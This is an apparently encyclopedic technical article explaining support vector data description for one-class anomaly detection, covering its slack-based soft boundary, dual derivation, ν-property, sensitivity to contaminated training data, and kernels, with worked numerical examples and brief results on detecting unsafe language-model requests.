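# Support vector data description and its soft-boundary form for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

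## Learning to recognise one class from its own examples

Support vector data description (SVDD) is a machine-learning method for one-class classification, which means learning to recognise one class from examples of that class alone. It finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the training examples and flags any later input that falls outside. David Tax and Robert Duin introduced the method at Delft University of Technology in 1999. Engineers have since used it to watch for equipment faults, and researchers have tested methods derived from it on images and, most recently, on requests to language models.

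The usual motivating example is machine monitoring. *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) describes a system that checks the condition of a running machine and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. Readings from the healthy machine are easy to collect because it produces them all day, but a full set of faulty readings would require breaking the machine in every possible way. The system therefore has only healthy readings to learn from. These form the target class, also called the normal class ("normal" here means ordinary, not normally distributed). *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) defines the general task as finding a description that separates the target class from "all other possible objects".

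One-class classification resembles outlier detection and open-set recognition. *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) distinguishes it from outlier detection by the training data. Outlier detection uses an unlabelled mixture of normal and abnormal cases, whereas one-class methods assume that every training example is normal. This distinction is less sharp in practice, because few people can be sure that every reading in a log is normal, and SVDD itself allows for a few abnormal ones. Open-set recognition starts from several known classes and adds the option of answering "none of these".

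### Why an ordinary classifier can fail

An engineer could still collect readings from a few faults and train a two-class classifier. If the only measurement is the temperature of a bearing, with healthy readings near 60 °C and overheating faults near 90 °C, a logistic classifier might compute the probability of "healthy" at temperature t as 1/(1 + exp((t − 75)/5)). This gives 0.953 at 60 °C and 0.9999992 at 5 °C, a temperature that this machine never reaches in healthy running. The classifier's confidence grows with distance from the dividing line at 75 °C, even where there were no training readings.

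Neural networks have the same weakness. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks of ReLU units, a very common kind. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. For almost any input x, the scaled input αx stays in a single region once α is large enough. There the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, with v_k and a_k constant, so the gap between the top class and each of the others grows linearly with α. The softmax function converts these scores into confidences that sum to one, and the top class's confidence approaches 100% as α grows. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have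 the same v_k in a region.

How much this matters for realistic inputs has to be measured, and the results vary. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on new photographs of the same kind, 0.800 on pictures of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise. A network trained on handwritten digits did better, with a mean confidence of 0.463 on noise. But scaling up uniform noise by a median factor of 1.5 raised the digit network's confidence to 99.9%; for the photograph network, the median factor was 8.1. Scaled noise mostly falls outside the range of valid pixel values, which is a fair objection to this test, but after the researchers projected it back into that range, each network still gave more than 98% of the inputs a confidence above 95%.

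Not every classifier has this flaw. The same paper shows that a network whose scores are sums of Gaussian functions centred on the training points approaches equal confidence in all classes far from the data. SVDD in its most common form uses the same measure of similarity, which fades with distance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one suitably built extra class to an ordinary network prevents overconfidence far from the data. The second class is a more persistent problem for the two-class approach. Classification relies on members of a class resembling one another, and *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that this assumption fails for anomalies, since a cracked shaft, for example, need not look anything like a blocked inlet.

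### Anomalous, out of distribution, unsafe

People discussing one-class detectors often confuse anomalies, out-of-distribution inputs and unsafe inputs. An anomaly is an input that does not belong to the target class. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data and may be harmful or harmless. An unsafe input asks for or leads to harm, whether or not it is statistically unusual.

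Suppose a company takes "harmless requests" as its target class and trains a detector on the log of an English-language cooking assistant, after removing anything harmful.

| Request | Out of distribution? | Unsafe? | Anomaly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to boil an egg | No | No | No |
| How to fill in a Portuguese tax return | Yes | No | No |
| How to hide sleeping tablets in a guest's soup | Hardly: it reads like other soup questions | Yes | Yes |
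| How to break into a hospital's computer network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column depends on which target class the company chose. If it had chosen "cooking questions", the tax question would be an anomaly but still harmless, and the soup question would arguably not be an anomaly but would still be unsafe. Under either choice, a detector that measures only distance from the training data will tend to flag the tax question and pass the soup question. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own approach may make the first error, scoring harmless material as anomalous because it is scarce in training. They use "unsafe" to cover requests for harmful content, toxic and hateful language, and adversarial attacks on a model's safeguards.

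Writers define "anomaly" in different ways. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define it as a point where the density of normal data is at or below some threshold. On their definition, a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, can count as an anomaly among cats. If anomalies are defined by class membership instead, the LaPerm is normal because it is a cat, and only a non-cat, such as a dog, is an anomaly. They also note that some writers reserve "outlier" for the rare cat and "novelty" for a new breed, but the methods for finding anomalies, outliers and novelties are essentially the same.

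### Scores, thresholds and grades

A detector takes a feature vector, which is a list of numbers describing an input, such as vibration strength at several frequencies, the pixels of an image, or activations inside a language model. It then computes an anomaly score, which in SVDD is the squared distance from the vector to the centre of the sphere. The operator sets a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. A normal input above the threshold is a false alarm, and an anomaly below it is a miss. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a large enough sphere contains all the data and raises no false alarms on them, but it misses most anomalies.

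Because the threshold is a separate choice, researchers usually evaluate a detector's scores before setting one. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here are invented scores from two detectors for six inputs.

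| Input | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Anomaly 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Anomaly 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Normal 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Normal 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Normal 3 | 3 | 2 |

Three anomalies and three normal inputs make nine pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. With detector A, the first two anomalies outscore all three normal inputs and the third outscores none, so the anomaly scores higher in 6/9 of the pairs, or about 0.67. With detector B, each anomaly outscores two of the three normal inputs, which also gives 6/9.

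Detectors A and B perform very differently in use. The true positive rate (TPR) at a 5% false positive rate (FPR) is the share of anomalies that a detector catches when its threshold flags 5% of normal inputs. With only three normal inputs, a single false alarm is an FPR of 33%, so the threshold has to be above all three of their scores. Detector A then catches two of the three anomalies, and detector B catches none, because a normal input has its highest score.

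AUROC and TPR at a low FPR can diverge as sharply in real results. Chen and colleagues applied the one-class SVM, a close relative of SVDD, to activations from several language models. On Ministral 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.829 and a TPR of 0.694 at 5% FPR. On LLaMA3 8B the AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.841, but the TPR was only 0.185, meaning the detector missed about four in five unsafe inputs. Some papers, including that of Hein and colleagues, instead fix the TPR at 95% and report the FPR, so comparing figures across papers requires care.

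Both measures require labelled anomalies, even though the training did not. Tax and Duin noted in 1999 that the training set is enough to estimate how many normal inputs a detector will reject, but that estimating how many anomalies it will accept requires assumptions about what the anomalies look like. A published AUROC therefore describes a detector's performance on the particular anomalies chosen for the test.

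### Estimating a density or drawing a boundary

One way to build a detector is to estimate the full probability density of the target class and flag inputs where the density is low. Ruff and colleagues express the aim of detection through level sets. For a chosen rate α, the level set is the smallest region that holds at least a share 1 − α of the normal data. For a standard bell curve and α = 0.05, it is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The detector needs only those two endpoints, but estimating the density amounts to estimating the level sets for every α at once. This extra work increases with the number of features, because classic density estimators that assume no particular shape need a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension to reach a fixed accuracy.

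SVDD builds on the support vector machine of Vladimir Vapnik, who gave the general reason for preferring the smaller problem. When data are limited, he wrote, "one should avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) justify the one-class SVM by the same principle in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, and add that their method still applies where the data have no well-defined density.

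A boundary method also depends less than a density estimate on the proportions of the training data. Suppose a technician records 1,000 readings from a pump at low speed but only 20 at full speed, spread over a similar range of values, because full-speed tests are hard to arrange. In service, the pump runs at full speed half the time. A density estimate reproduces the proportions in the training data, so full speed looks about fifty times less likely than low speed. A threshold that cuts off the least likely 5% of the training data then excludes all full-speed running, and the alarm sounds half the time. A boundary needs only the extent of the data, which the 20 readings may be enough to mark. Hussein and Anwar (2025), in *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, describe boundary methods as usually insensitive to how densely the sample fills the target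 class. This is fully true only if the boundary encloses all the training data. A method that may leave 5% outside could easily exclude the 20 full-speed readings, which make up only 2% of the total.

Boundary methods also rely on an assumption about anomalies, although they train on none. Ruff and colleagues explain that the one-class SVM implicitly treats anomalies as uniformly spread over the input space. If they are, the chance of missing one is proportional to the volume inside the boundary, so the smallest region that holds the target class is the best choice. If anomalies cluster close to the normal data, a small volume is a much weaker guarantee of catching them.

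Learning a boundary does not always work better than estimating a density. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates density by combining several bell curves, had a higher AUROC than the one-class SVM on five of six language models. They had about 206,000 safe examples per model, whereas Vapnik's advice to prefer boundaries was for people with little data.

### From the first sphere to Deep SVDD

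Before SVDD, Bernhard Schölkopf had used the smallest enclosing sphere in his 1997 thesis to help estimate a classifier's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. Tax and Duin used the sphere itself to describe the data. They presented the method in April 1999 as the "Support Vector Domain Description", though the conclusions of that paper already call it "Support Vector Data Description". Their 2004 article in *Machine Learning* is the standard treatment of the method and also shows how to tighten the sphere when a few counter-examples are available.

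The one-class SVM appeared in the same year as the first SVDD paper. It aims to find a simple region that a new normal point falls outside with a probability chosen in advance. To do this, it separates the data from the origin with a hyperplane (a flat surface), whereas SVDD uses a sphere. The two methods are equivalent with the Gaussian similarity that most users choose. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) gives a longer account. It began as a Microsoft technical report and was published in *Neural Computation* in 2001.

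Both methods leave the choice of features to the user, which is hard for images and text. Neural networks can learn features, but earlier deep detectors mostly adapted networks trained for other tasks, such as compressing or generating data. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen et al., 2018) introduced Deep SVDD, which trains the network directly to map the target class into a small sphere.

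## The smallest sphere, slack penalties and the soft boundary

Choosing a sphere means choosing a centre a and a radius R. The simplest version of SVDD takes N training points, x₁ to x_N, and looks for the smallest sphere that contains all of them:

minimise R², subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every i

Here ‖xᵢ − a‖ is the distance from the i-th point to the centre. Minimising R² gives the same sphere as minimising R and makes the algebra easier. This is the "hard" version of the problem, in which no point may lie outside the sphere.

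Suppose a sensor on a healthy machine records 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a loose cable caused the 10, but the engineer does not know this. In one dimension, a sphere is an interval. The smallest interval that contains all five readings runs from 0 to 10, so its centre is 5 and its radius is 5. A later reading of 7 would pass as normal, although no good reading was near it. Without the bad reading, the interval would run only from 0 to 3.

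### Paying for points outside

Tax and Duin expected this problem. In their 1999 paper they warned that a sphere around every point can be very sensitive to the most remote ones, and they took a remedy from Vapnik's support vector machine, which was to let points lie outside at a price. Each training point gets a slack ξᵢ (the Greek letter xi), and the problem becomes:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

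A point inside or on the sphere needs no slack. A point outside needs slack of at least ‖xᵢ − a‖² − R², the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds the squared radius. The constant C is the penalty per unit of slack. Increasing C expands the sphere to take in remote points that a lower penalty would leave outside.

With C = 0.4, the best interval for the five readings has centre 4.2 and radius 3.2, so it runs from 1 to 7.4. The readings 0 and 10 are outside. Their squared distances from the centre are 17.64 and 33.64, and R² is 10.24, so their slacks are 7.40 and 23.40. The objective value is 10.24 + 0.4 × 30.80 = 22.56. The hard sphere is still allowed, but its objective value is higher, at 25.

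Many writers, including Ruff and colleagues in the Deep SVDD paper, write the slack penalty as 1/(νN) instead of C. The two forms are equivalent, with ν = 1/(NC). For five points, C = 0.4 corresponds to ν = 0.5. The parameter ν is easier to interpret because it refers directly to a fraction of the training data.

Slack is harder to picture because it is the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius. The reading 10 is 2.6 units beyond the edge of the interval and the reading 0 is 1 unit beyond it, but the slack for 10 is more than three times the slack for 0. Pauwels and Ambekar (2011), in *One Class Classification for Anomaly Detection*, argue that the SVDD slack variables lack a clear geometric meaning. They propose two other definitions and report that one of them is more robust to outliers.

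### From a sphere to a set of weights

Most solvers for kernel SVDD find the sphere indirectly, by solving an equivalent problem called the dual, in which every training point has a weight. Deriving the dual in full shows exactly what slack does.

The problem above is not convex in R, so a solver could in principle stop at a solution that is only locally best. Wang, Chung and Wang, in *Theoretical analysis for solution of support vector data description* (2011), still described the uniqueness of the SVDD solution as an unsolved question. Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* (2013), use a convex version whose variable is the squared radius, written here as ρ = R², and prove that the optimal centre is unique.

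The first step is to fold the constraints into the cost. Each distance constraint gets a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0, and each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0 gets a multiplier γᵢ ≥ 0. The combined expression, the Lagrangian, is:

L = ρ + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ(ρ + ξᵢ − ‖xᵢ − a‖²) − Σ γᵢξᵢ

For any sphere that obeys the constraints, the two subtracted sums are zero or positive, so L is at most the true objective value. The minimum of L over all spheres is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable objective value, whatever the multipliers are. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that maximize this bound.

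Collecting the terms in ρ and in each ξᵢ gives:

L = ρ(1 − Σ αᵢ) + Σ ξᵢ(C − αᵢ − γᵢ) + Σ αᵢ‖xᵢ − a‖²

Next we minimise L over ρ. Only the first term depends on ρ, and it is linear with slope 1 − Σ αᵢ. Unless this slope is zero, L has no lower limit and the bound is useless, so the weights αᵢ must sum to 1.

The slope with respect to each ξᵢ must also be zero, which gives αᵢ = C − γᵢ. Since γᵢ cannot be negative, no weight αᵢ can exceed C.

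What remains is Σ αᵢ‖xᵢ − a‖², a weighted sum of squared distances. The centre that minimises it is the weighted mean of the points, a = Σ αᵢxᵢ. Substituting this centre gives the dual:

maximise Σ αᵢ‖xᵢ‖² − ‖Σ αᵢxᵢ‖², subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

If the weights are treated as probabilities, the dual chooses them to maximise the variance of the data, which favours remote points. The hard problem has the same dual without the upper limit C, so the only effect of slack in the dual is to cap each point's weight.

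For the five readings with C = 0.4, the two extremes, 0 and 10, each take the maximum weight of 0.4. That leaves 0.2 for one of the others. Giving it to the reading 3 produces a variance of 20.64, giving it to 2 produces 21.44, and giving it to 1 produces 22.56. The dual maximises the variance, so the weight goes to 1, and the centre is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.2. The dual value of 22.56 equals the objective value of the sphere found earlier. That sphere is therefore optimal, because no sphere can have an objective value below a dual value.

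Chang and colleagues prove that such a match always exists. Their proof needs only one sphere that strictly satisfies every constraint, which is easy to construct by making all the slacks large. Some new detectors still use the dual. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a variant of it to fit the boundary, whereas many other deep detectors use a simplified sphere.

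### Support vectors and the test for a new point

At the optimum, L equals the true cost, so every subtracted term must be zero. For each training point, this means γᵢξᵢ = 0 and αᵢ(ρ + ξᵢ − ‖xᵢ − a‖²) = 0. Together, these conditions link the point's weight αᵢ to whether it lies inside, on or outside the sphere.

- A point strictly inside the sphere has weight 0.
- A point with a weight strictly between 0 and C is exactly on the sphere.
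- A point outside the sphere has positive slack, so its γᵢ is 0 and its weight is exactly C.

A point on the sphere can also have a weight of exactly 0 or C, but this is a coincidence of the data. The points with non-zero weight are the support vectors. In the example they are 0, 1 and 10:

| Reading | Squared distance to 4.2 | Slack | Weight | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.64 | 7.40 | 0.4 | Outside |
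| 1 | 10.24 | 0 | 0.2 | On the boundary |
| 2 | 4.84 | 0 | 0 | Inside |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | Inside |
| 10 | 33.64 | 23.40 | 0.4 | Outside |

The distance from the centre to any point with a weight strictly between 0 and C is the radius R. Here that point is the reading 1, so R = 3.2.

To test a new input z, the detector computes its squared distance to the centre and flags it if the result exceeds R². Writing the centre as a weighted mean turns this into:

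‖z − a‖² = z·z − 2 Σ αᵢ(z·xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

For z = 7 this is 49 − 58.8 + 17.64 = 7.84, which is less than 10.24, so the detector accepts a reading of 7. It flags a reading of 0.5, whose squared distance is 13.69. The last sum does not involve z, so a program can compute it once and store it. The formula also uses the data only through inner products between pairs of points, which later allows a kernel to bend the boundary.

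Support vectors also give an estimate of how many normal inputs the detector will reject. Tax and Duin imagine leaving out one training point and fitting the sphere again. If the point was not a support vector, the sphere stays the same and still contains it. If it was, the sphere can shrink and leave the point outside. The estimated rejection rate is therefore the number of support vectors divided by N, which is 3/5 in the example. Refitting by hand with C held at 0.4 confirms this. The new sphere excludes the omitted reading when it is 0, 1 or 10, and includes it when it is 2 or 3. A detector that rejects three in five normal inputs would be useless, so a real user would choose a much smaller ν.

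### What ν guarantees

Under the ν-property, at most a fraction ν of the training points lie outside the sphere, and at least a fraction ν are support vectors. Schölkopf and his co-authors proved this for the one-class SVM. For SVDD, the proof takes a few lines once the weights are known.

Every point outside the sphere has weight exactly C, and all the weights sum to 1. So if n points are outside, nC ≤ 1, which means n ≤ 1/C = νN. This proves the first part. For the second, suppose there are m support vectors. Each has weight at most C, and their weights sum to 1, so mC ≥ 1 and m ≥ νN.

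In the example, ν = 0.5. Two of the five points are outside the sphere (0.4, below the limit ν), and three are support vectors (0.6, above ν).

The property applies only to the training points. It does not guarantee that the points left outside are the bad ones or fix the false alarm rate on new data.

### Extreme settings of C

The five readings show what happens across the whole range of C.

| C | ν | Centre | Radius | Readings outside |
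|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | Anything from 4 to 5 | None, or 0 and 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 and 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0, 1 and 10 |
| 0.1 | (2) | 3.2 | 0 | All five |

When C is 1 or more, the cap has no effect, because weights that sum to 1 cannot exceed 1, and the solution is the hard sphere. Chang and colleagues prove this for C > 1 and point out that a user who wants the hard sphere can run a soft solver with such a C. In the example, the hard sphere appears once C exceeds 0.5, because its two support vectors each have a weight of 0.5.

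At the other end, C below 1/N makes the radius zero. Reducing R² by one unit subtracts 1 from the objective. It also raises the slack of each point by at most one unit, which adds at most NC in total. If NC is less than 1, shrinking the sphere therefore always lowers the objective. The centre is then the ordinary mean of the data, and the detector flags every input that is not exactly at the centre.

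The original problem has a solution even when C < 1/N. Tax and Duin had concluded that it has none, because N weights of at most C each cannot sum to 1, but this rules out only a solution to the dual. Chang and colleagues trace the error to the usual derivation, which sets the derivative with respect to R to zero. This gives R(1 − Σ αᵢ) = 0, which forces the weights to sum to 1 only if R is not zero. Users of the group's SVDD software, built on the LIBSVM package, had run into infeasible problems as a result. Writing the setting as ν between 0 and 1 avoids these problems, because C < 1/N would mean ν > 1.

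In the row for C = 0.5, both 0 and 10 have the full weight of 0.5, so no point has a weight between 0 and C from which to read off the radius. With R² = 25 there is no slack and the objective is 25. With R² = 16 each of the two points has a slack of 9, and the objective is 16 + 0.5 × 18 = 25 again. Every radius in between gives the same value, so the software's convention for choosing one determines whether the detector flags a reading of 0. Chang and colleagues take the middle of the range of R², here 20.5, which gives a radius of about 4.53 and leaves both 0 and 10 outside.

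This ambiguity can arise only when νN is a whole number, because it requires every point with nonzero weight to have a weight of exactly C. The radius can still be unique when νN is a whole number. For example, three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with C = 0.5 have νN = 2, but each has a weight of 1/3, so all three are on the circle and determine its radius.

Chang and colleagues prove that squaring the slacks in the objective, which makes the penalty C Σ ξᵢ², removes the ambiguity because the problem then always has a single solution. Each point's weight becomes 2C times its slack, limited only by the requirement that the weights sum to 1, so the most distant points have even more influence on the centre.

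### The mean of the worst distances

There is another way to read the soft problem that makes its behaviour easier to predict. Hold the centre fixed and write dᵢ for the squared distance of point i. The only remaining choice is ρ, and the cost is:

ρ + (1/(νN)) Σ max(0, dᵢ − ρ)

If n points are outside, raising ρ by a small δ adds δ to the first term and subtracts nδ/(νN) from the second. This reduces the objective when n is greater than νN, whereas lowering ρ reduces it when n is smaller. The best ρ is therefore the level at which the number of points outside crosses νN. Ruff and colleagues use this argument to prove the ν-property for soft-boundary Deep SVDD, which keeps the centre fixed during training.

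Now put the best ρ back into the cost. If νN is a whole number k, exactly k points count, and the cost is ρ + (1/k)(sum of the k largest dᵢ − kρ). The two terms in ρ cancel, leaving the mean of the k largest squared distances. If νN is not whole, the next point counts in part. In the example νN = 2.5, so the cost at the centre 4.2 is the two largest squared distances plus half of the third, divided by 2.5:

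(33.64 + 17.64 + 0.5 × 10.24) / 2.5 = 22.56

This is the optimal cost again. It also shows the weights, which are 1/2.5 = 0.4 for a point that counts in full and 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 for the one that counts by half.

Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced the same formula in finance, where the mean of the worst fraction of losses is called conditional value-at-risk. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) describes the same connection for the two-class ν-SVM, which minimises this measure of the classifier's errors plus a term that keeps the classifier simple.

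SVDD chooses the centre that minimises the mean of the largest ν fraction of squared distances. When ν is at most 1/N, only the farthest point counts, and the result is the hard sphere. When ν is 1, every point counts equally, and the centre is the ordinary mean. For any ν in between, points well inside the sphere do not affect the solution. In the example with C = 0.4, the reading 3 could move to 7 without changing it.

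### Does slack protect against bad training data?

Tax and Duin say that SVDD allows points outside the sphere in order to become robust against outliers in the training set. Each of these points still pulls the centre towards itself, with weight C, the largest weight that any point can have. *RoCA* (2025), which proposes a detector for time series, describes soft boundaries much as Tax and Duin do. It says that samples that cross the border count as anomalies and do not contribute to the model of normal data, which is wrong for SVDD.

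For the five readings, C = 0.4 places the bad reading 10 outside the interval, but the centre is 4.2, whereas the centre of the good readings is 1.5. The interval accepts readings up to 7.4 and rejects 0, which is a good reading. No value of C excludes 10 without also excluding 0, as the table of settings shows. Tax and Duin noted that a smaller C "may also remove valuable objects".

The cap also doesn't limit how far one bad reading can move the centre. If the loose cable had produced 100 instead of 10, the weights would be the same, the centre would be 40.2, and the detector would accept everything from 1 to 79.4. Slack only reduces how far the centre moves per unit change in the bad reading from 0.5 to 0.4. A Gaussian kernel removes this danger because it limits how far apart two points can be in the feature space.

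The cap limits each point's weight more tightly in large data sets, where C is small. If a share ε of the training points is bad, their combined weight is at most εN × C = ε/ν. With ν = 0.05, one bad point among 1,000 can have at most 2% of the total weight, whereas in the hard sphere it could have up to half.

But the same formula undermines the common practice, recommended by Ruff and colleagues, of setting ν to the fraction of outliers one expects in the training data. If that estimate is correct, ε/ν is 1, and the cap places no limit on the combined weight of the outliers. In the example, the true fraction is 0.2, so this choice gives C = 1, which is the hard sphere.

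The outcome then depends on where the bad points are. The next table gives approximate results for 1,000 readings, with the good ones spread evenly from 0 to 3.

| Bad readings | ν | Accepted range | Bad readings flagged | Good readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 to 2.93 | All | 5% |
| 25 at −7 and 25 at 10 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 2.98 | All | 1% |
| 50 at 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 to 10.00 | None | 3% |
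| 50 at 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 to 9.92 | All, barely | 5% |
| 50 at 10 | 0.20 | 0.47 to 4.88 | All | 16% |

Slack works very well against a single bad reading and against bad readings on opposite sides, whose pulls cancel. Against fifty identical bad readings, with ν set to their true share, it fails completely. They all lie exactly on the boundary, so the detector accepts them, and the only readings it flags are good ones. Raising ν to 0.20 brings the boundary back to about 5, but at the cost of one good reading in six. Accidental contamination often looks like this last case, since a loose cable or a mislabelled batch tends to produce the same error many times. (Someone who contaminates the data on purpose can choose the worst position, which is a separate problem.)

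### Experiments with contaminated data

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, measured how contamination affects several detectors. In their image tests, they trained on one class of pictures mixed with some from the other nine classes. One detector was Deep SVDD with the mean-distance objective, which minimises the average squared distance to the centre and has no slack. Its AUROC on handwritten digits fell from 0.910 with 0.1% contamination to 0.858 with 5%, 0.824 with 10% and 0.770 with 20%.

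They also tested the soft-boundary objective with ν set to the true share of anomalies in each training set, an advantage few real users would have.

| Data set | Share of anomalies | AUROC, mean-distance | AUROC, soft-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 31.6% | 0.682 | 0.624 |
| Arrhythmia | 14.6% | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| Cardio | 9.6% | 0.645 | 0.623 |
| Thyroid | 2.5% | 0.783 | 0.813 |
| Satimage-2 | 1.2% | 0.867 | 0.819 |
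| Handwritten digits | 20% | 0.770 | 0.746 |
| Clothing pictures | 20% | 0.684 | 0.591 |

The soft boundary did worse than the mean-distance objective on six of the seven datasets. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs (on Cardio, the standard deviations were 0.054 and 0.094), but the gap on Arrhythmia is much too large to explain that way. The mean-distance objective was also slightly ahead in the original Deep SVDD experiments, and Ruff and colleagues suggested that this might be because their training data contained no anomalies. If that were the whole reason, the soft boundary should have moved ahead once anomalies were present, but in these tests it mostly did not.

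This may be because the soft-boundary loss averages the largest squared distances. If the anomalies are the most remote points and ν matches their share of the data, the loss is close to the mean squared distance of the anomalies alone, so reducing it trains the network to pull them toward the center. The mean-distance objective gives every point equal weight. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can only be partial because in practice the anomalies overlap with the normal data.

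Contamination also harms other kinds of detector, though not equally. *Serial-OE* (2025), a study of anomalous machine sounds, found that every method it tested performed worse as contamination increased. *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025) reports a milder effect on a collection of emails containing spam. As anomalies rose from 1% to 5% of the training data, the AUROC of its method fell gradually but stayed above 0.95. An older, related method was even more stable, which the paper attributes to averaging over all the training samples. Neither study tested SVDD, and 5% is low compared with some of the contamination levels in the table.

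### Taking weight away from remote points

One way to keep remote points from having their full weight is to stop the penalty from growing once a point is far enough out. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* describes this for two-class classifiers, where the "ramp loss" caps the penalty for each error at a fixed maximum, which suppresses the influence of outliers.

For the five readings, with C = 1 and a maximum penalty of 5 per point, the best solution is the interval from 0 to 3. Its objective is 7.25, made up of 2.25 for the squared radius and 5 for the reading at 10. Moving that reading to 100 changes neither the interval nor the total. However, the cap makes the problem non-convex. The hard sphere, with an objective of 25, is now a local minimum. No small change to its centre or radius improves it, so a solver that starts there will stay there.

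Kim and colleagues change the weights gradually instead. They train a detector, score every training example, and train again with each example weighted according to its score. The weight follows an S-shaped curve that is near 1 for the lowest scores, 0.5 at the median and near 0 for the highest. Repeating this process with Deep SVDD and the mean-distance objective raised the AUROC from 0.645 to 0.853 on Cardio and from 0.682 to 0.807 on Satellite. On digits with 20% contamination, the AUROC rose only from 0.770 to 0.782, and on clothing pictures with 5% contamination it fell slightly, from 0.746 to 0.736. Much of the difficulty is knowing when to stop. The best round on those clothing pictures reached 0.839, but finding that round requires labelled anomalies.

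*RoCA* argues that methods of this kind fail to use the information that the suspicious examples could provide about anomalies. It adds a loss term that identifies likely anomalies in the training data and uses them as counter-examples.

*Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) uses data depth, which measures how central a point is by solving a separate problem for each point instead of fitting one description to all the data. In the classic version on a line, a point's depth is the share of the data at or below it or the share at or above it, whichever is smaller. The reading 2 has a depth of 3/5, and 0 and 10 both have a depth of 1/5. Moving the bad reading from 10 to 100 leaves the depths of the other four unchanged, so its influence is limited. But depth does not identify 10 as any stranger than 0.

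All these remedies assume that remote examples are probably bad, but a pump with 1,000 readings at low speed and 20 at full speed has remote examples that are good. A method that gives its most remote examples a weight near zero would discount the full-speed readings along with those from the loose cable, and nothing in the unlabelled data distinguishes the two.

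## Kernels and the shape of the boundary

The data in a target class rarely fill a sphere. For example, the readings of two sensors on a healthy machine may rise and fall together along a curve, forming a bent strip. The smallest circle around the strip also encloses a large empty area inside the bend, so an anomaly there is classified as normal. Slack cannot fix this, because it changes the circle's size and position but not its shape.

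SVDD gets a better-fitting boundary by mapping every input x to a new vector Φ(x) and finding the smallest sphere around the mapped points. The dual problem and the test for a new point use the data only through inner products, so a program can use a kernel function K(x, y) that gives Φ(x)·Φ(y) without computing Φ(x) or Φ(y). For inputs with two features, for example, K(x, y) = (x·y)² is the inner product of the mapped vectors (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) and (y₁², √2y₁y₂, y₂²). The inputs that map inside the sphere in feature space fill a region with a curved boundary that need not be spherical.

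### Polynomial and Gaussian kernels

The kernel (x·y)² belongs to the polynomial family, K(x, y) = (x·y)^d, which works well in many two-class problems. This family works badly in SVDD because it exaggerates differences in length, mapping a vector of length r to one of length r^d. With d = 6, a reading of length 1 keeps its length, but a reading of length 2 maps to a vector of length 64. The longest readings therefore determine the sphere. All readings of length 1 map to points within 2 units of one another, near the origin of a space in which the sphere is tens of units wide, so the boundary can hardly reflect a gap between them. The result also depends on where the user puts the zero of the scale, which is unrelated to the machine's health.

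The Gaussian kernel avoids both problems:

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²)

The Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, so shifting both by the same amount doesn't change its value. Every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, so every mapped point has length 1. The squared distance between two mapped points is 2 − 2K(x, y), which never exceeds 2. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, Tax and Duin (2001) chose the Gaussian kernel over the polynomial one because it appeared to give particularly tight descriptions.

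With this kernel, the squared distance from a new input z to the centre is:

‖Φ(z) − a‖² = 1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

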